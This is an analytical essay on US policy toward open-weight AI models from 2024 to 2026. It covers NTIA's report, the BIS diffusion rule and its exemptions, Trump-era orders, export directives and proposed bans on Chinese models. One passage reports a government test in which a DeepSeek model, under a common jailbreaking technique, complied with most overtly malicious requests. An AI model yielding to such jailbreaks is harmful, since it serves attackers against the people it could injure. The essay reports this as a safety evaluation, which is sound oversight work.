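People who wanted stricter rules published fewer and less direct reactions. The Center for AI Policy got much of the forecasting it had asked for in March, but only the possibility of limits on high-risk weights. When it criticized Llama 3.1 at about the time of the report, it urged Congress to set minimum safety standards, so it evidently did not think voluntary testing was enough. A reader concerned about existential risk commented under the From the New World post that NTIA's position seemed "pretty sensible". The reader's priority was to keep restriction a real option, and the reader thought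 a clear roadmap would reduce the pressure to suppress current models.

The report is a strong rebuttal of the narrow fear that NTIA would recommend a ban. NTIA could have recommended a ban or a licensing scheme but advised against restrictions, partly because they would do harm of their own. Davidson told the Associated Press that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk" and that the report reflected "a more balanced view" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). If he was right that the mood had changed, the fear may have been more reasonable in late 2023 than the outcome makes it look. Caution about restrictions also had support in Congress. In December 2024, Mozilla (2024) welcomed a House task force's finding that there was insufficient evidence to restrict open-source models.

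The rebuttal covers only models available at the time. In its press release, NTIA (2024) advised the government to "refrain from immediately restricting" open weights, and its fact sheet limited this advice to "currently available systems". The lawyers Meyer and Tsang accordingly told companies in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that the agency "has not ruled out restricting access to certain models". They contrasted its approach with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature had just passed and the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to prevent unsafe modifications and be able to shut a model down, which is hard to do once the weights are public.

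The report therefore did contain options for later restrictions, but calling it a plan for them overstates how far officials had got. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, later took up some of those options, proposing to ban open models that fail safety assessments and to enforce the ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies. But in July 2024 NTIA set no thresholds or timetable, drafted no rule, and left the legal questions to others. Before anyone could restrict a model under its scheme, the government would have had to build the monitoring system, agree on what level of risk was too high, and find that a model had reached it.

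## What the US government did about open weights afterwards

Between the consultation and December 2026, the federal government appears to have adopted no measure that stopped American developers from publishing model weights. It did restrict closed models, and it kept some Chinese open-weight models off its own systems. The most serious attempt to make open weights easier to control began in Congress before NTIA had finished its report.

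### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) with colleagues from both parties. The bill would have amended the 2018 export-control statute to let BIS require licences for exporting AI systems that endanger national security, and for Americans helping foreigners to build such systems. The sponsors took most of their examples of dangerous abilities from Biden's order.

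Reuters reported that the bill would remove legal obstacles to controlling exports of open-source AI. The bill is better evidence for the fears of 2024 than most of NTIA's questions, because its sponsors were trying to create a power to control these exports rather than asking whether anyone should use it. But BIS would still have had to write a rule before anyone needed a licence. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3. The full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

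### The AI diffusion rule

BIS went ahead under its existing powers. Its AI diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of the rule was about advanced chips, but it also created a new control under which a company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany. The control also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on certain American-controlled hardware. It put no new limits on using a model through an API.

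The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that anyone who steals a model's weights can instantly copy them anywhere in the world, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove safeguards. BIS exempted weights that developers post online, although both concerns apply at least as much to them.

Note 1 to the new entry on the control list explicitly excludes any model whose weights have been "published", as the existing export regulations define the term. It also excludes privately held versions of a published model if the extra training stays below a limit. Note 2 excludes closed models that are less capable than the best published one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal them. The guidelines for approved data centres end with a further exemption for the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, a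 database of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

BIS gave several reasons for leaving open weights alone:

- It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret.
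- It thought the benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks "for now". Its examples were small groups researching safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small firms building translation software.

BIS cited NTIA's July 2024 report twice, to support the exemption and for the commitment to keep monitoring open models and consider action if the risks grew. So NTIA's advice influenced a binding rule, and in favour of open weights. However, the first two reasons describe the state of the technology in January 2025, and BIS wrote only that it was not imposing controls "today".

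The way BIS issued the rule was less reassuring, because it invited comments only after the rule had taken effect. The civil society groups that wrote to Raimondo in March 2024 had wanted a chance to comment before any export controls on open models were imposed. BIS pointed out that the 2018 statute let it make these changes without prior notice and comment.

### Llama 3.1 405B under the rule

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of that year, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 per cent of the threshold. The rule would therefore have allowed Meta to export the weights without a licence even if it had kept them private. Because Meta had published them, Note 1 also exempted them.

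Suppose another company downloads Llama, trains it further and keeps the result private. An extra 10^25 operations would bring the total to 4.8 × 10^25, well below the threshold, but an extra 7 × 10^25 would bring it to 1.08 × 10^26, which is above it. Note 1 allows extra training of up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever is higher. If Llama is the best published model, a quarter is 0.95 × 10^25, so the limit is 2 × 10^25, and the extra 7 × 10^25 operations exceed it. The company would then need a licence to send the new weights abroad privately, but not to publish them for everyone, including foreign governments.

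A more powerful open release would also have loosened the controls on closed models. Suppose Meta had published a successor trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and that no one could have matched it with fewer. Meta would have needed no licence, and under Note 2 other companies could have exported closed models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations without one.

Whether Meta's weights counted as published was open to argument. The regulations treat weights as published if the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, and Meta's licence attaches conditions to redistribution. BIS doesn't seem to have intended those conditions to matter, since it defined closed weights as those "that are not published" and treated open-weight models as the alternative.

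Companies never had to comply with the control on weights, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. The rule's official record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to an entry in the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rescission removed both the control on closed weights and the written exemption for open ones, but the older exemption for published technology did not depend on this rule.

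### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had led to NTIA's recommendations. The revocation ended the reporting duty for developers of the largest models and placed no restriction on open weights. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the old order and asked for a new plan.

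In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It recommended helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It also told NTIA to bring companies together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. NTIA had asked in 2024 about both supporting and restricting open weights, but the plan tasked it only with supporting them. The plan was a policy statement and could not bind a later administration.

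Trump's next major order on AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), mainly attacked state AI laws and did not restrict open weights. If anything, it made bills such as California's SB 1047 less likely to succeed by setting up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

No agency appears to have built the monitoring system that NTIA recommended. The diffusion rule would have created a small part of it by having officials at the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy determine which open model was the most powerful. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its work is the closest equivalent since then. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's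 most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. This was useful evidence of the kind NTIA had asked for, but CAISI did not say what result would justify government action.

### Restrictions on closed models in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The department was treating a foreigner's access to a hosted model as an export, although its own BIS had not restricted API access in the diffusion rule seventeen months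 earlier.

The directive shows that the government could impose export controls on AI models abruptly, as advocates had feared in 2024. But it worked because Anthropic held the weights and could switch the service off, which Meta could not have done for copies of Llama on other people's machines. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), drawing on a report by Agence France-Presse, describes businesses turning to open models, including Chinese ones, after the administration limited access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

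Trump also signed an executive order in June on testing advanced models before release. Officials finished the resulting guidelines, which set up a voluntary review, in early August. The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 August that the guidelines exempted American companies' open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* adds that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the exact wording and the reasons for the exemption remain unclear. Tech Brew guessed that the administration wanted more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

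The exemption is good news for people who feared a licensing system, but it fits poorly with NTIA's advice on testing. NTIA had wanted officials to decide which models needed testing before their developers released the weights. The 2026 guidelines ask developers that can withdraw a model to submit it for review, but exempt American developers that cannot.

### Chinese open-weight models

The measures in force against Chinese models mostly cover the government's own use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and other states followed. The defence authorization act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it on defence contracts. These rules restrict the use of open-weight models, but they don't stop a private company or a hobbyist from downloading one.

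BIS had also put Zhipu, another Chinese developer, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. American firms need a licence to supply listed companies with goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations. The listing doesn't stop Zhipu from publishing models, and it released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model under a permissive licence, on 13 June 2026, the day after Commerce's directive to Anthropic. There was talk in 2026 of blacklisting more Chinese AI companies, which might slow their work but would leave their published weights in circulation.

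Other proposals went further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics read as making it a crime to download DeepSeek's models. A bipartisan bill of June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. In July 2026 reports circulated that officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, though the reports described no decision. Such a ban would have been by far the broadest restriction on open weights. Anthropic mentioned the reports in its statement denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

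Part of the motive was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. OpenAI had already said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Neither accusation changed any rule on open weights. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

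Industry responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compared open weights to the open-source software that the US military and federal agencies already use. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported 32 original signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

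The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked for laws against specific misconduct involving distillation rather than limits on the technique. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software and benefit from cheap models, so their agreement is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how large the risks are.

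### How far open models trail closed ones

BIS had justified its exemption partly by the gap between open and closed models, and that gap has narrowed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from early 2026 or before, said the best open models performed about 15 per cent worse than closed ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price. The one-point figure probably understates the gap, because R Street is arguing against restrictions and models with similar benchmark scores can differ more in practical work.

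Neither figure measures the time lag between open and closed models, which affects how long NTIA has to make policy. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones, near the short end of the range that commenters gave NTIA in 2024. Those open models were Chinese, so American restrictions on American developers would no longer reach them.

### Whether a ban could work or be lawful

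Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can find the company that holds unpublished weights, but after publication it would have to find everyone with a copy. A ban on publishing could therefore be effective against American companies while Chinese developers went on releasing comparable models. A ban on using Chinese models would be easiest to enforce against large companies and cloud providers, and very hard against someone running a model on their own computer.

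Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would do to digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, took up the subject in October in a paper titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

Whether a ban would be legal depends on what it covers. A licence requirement for publishing weights raises the free-speech question from 2024, which no court has clearly settled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, when it required censors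 to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and give the filmmaker prompt access to a court. Similar safeguards would give a government a better chance of defending its licensing system if judges later decided that weights are speech.

A ban on Chinese models would raise other problems. The President's main emergency-powers statute does not let him block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they halted Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Model weights might count as such materials, though nobody has tested this. Congress could avoid that limit by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, largely because of the data TikTok could send to China. A company can run GLM 5.2 on its own servers without sending any data to Zhipu, so the government would need a different justification,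 such as hidden flaws in the model or its potential for misuse.

Some of the disagreement is about what people want from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, but that open weights also remove any gatekeeper who could stop criminals from using it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers open a model in stages, according to its assessed risks and demonstrated safety. This would place more demands on open developers than the August guidelines do.

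After those guidelines, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It argued that the models benefit many industries, including by lowering costs.
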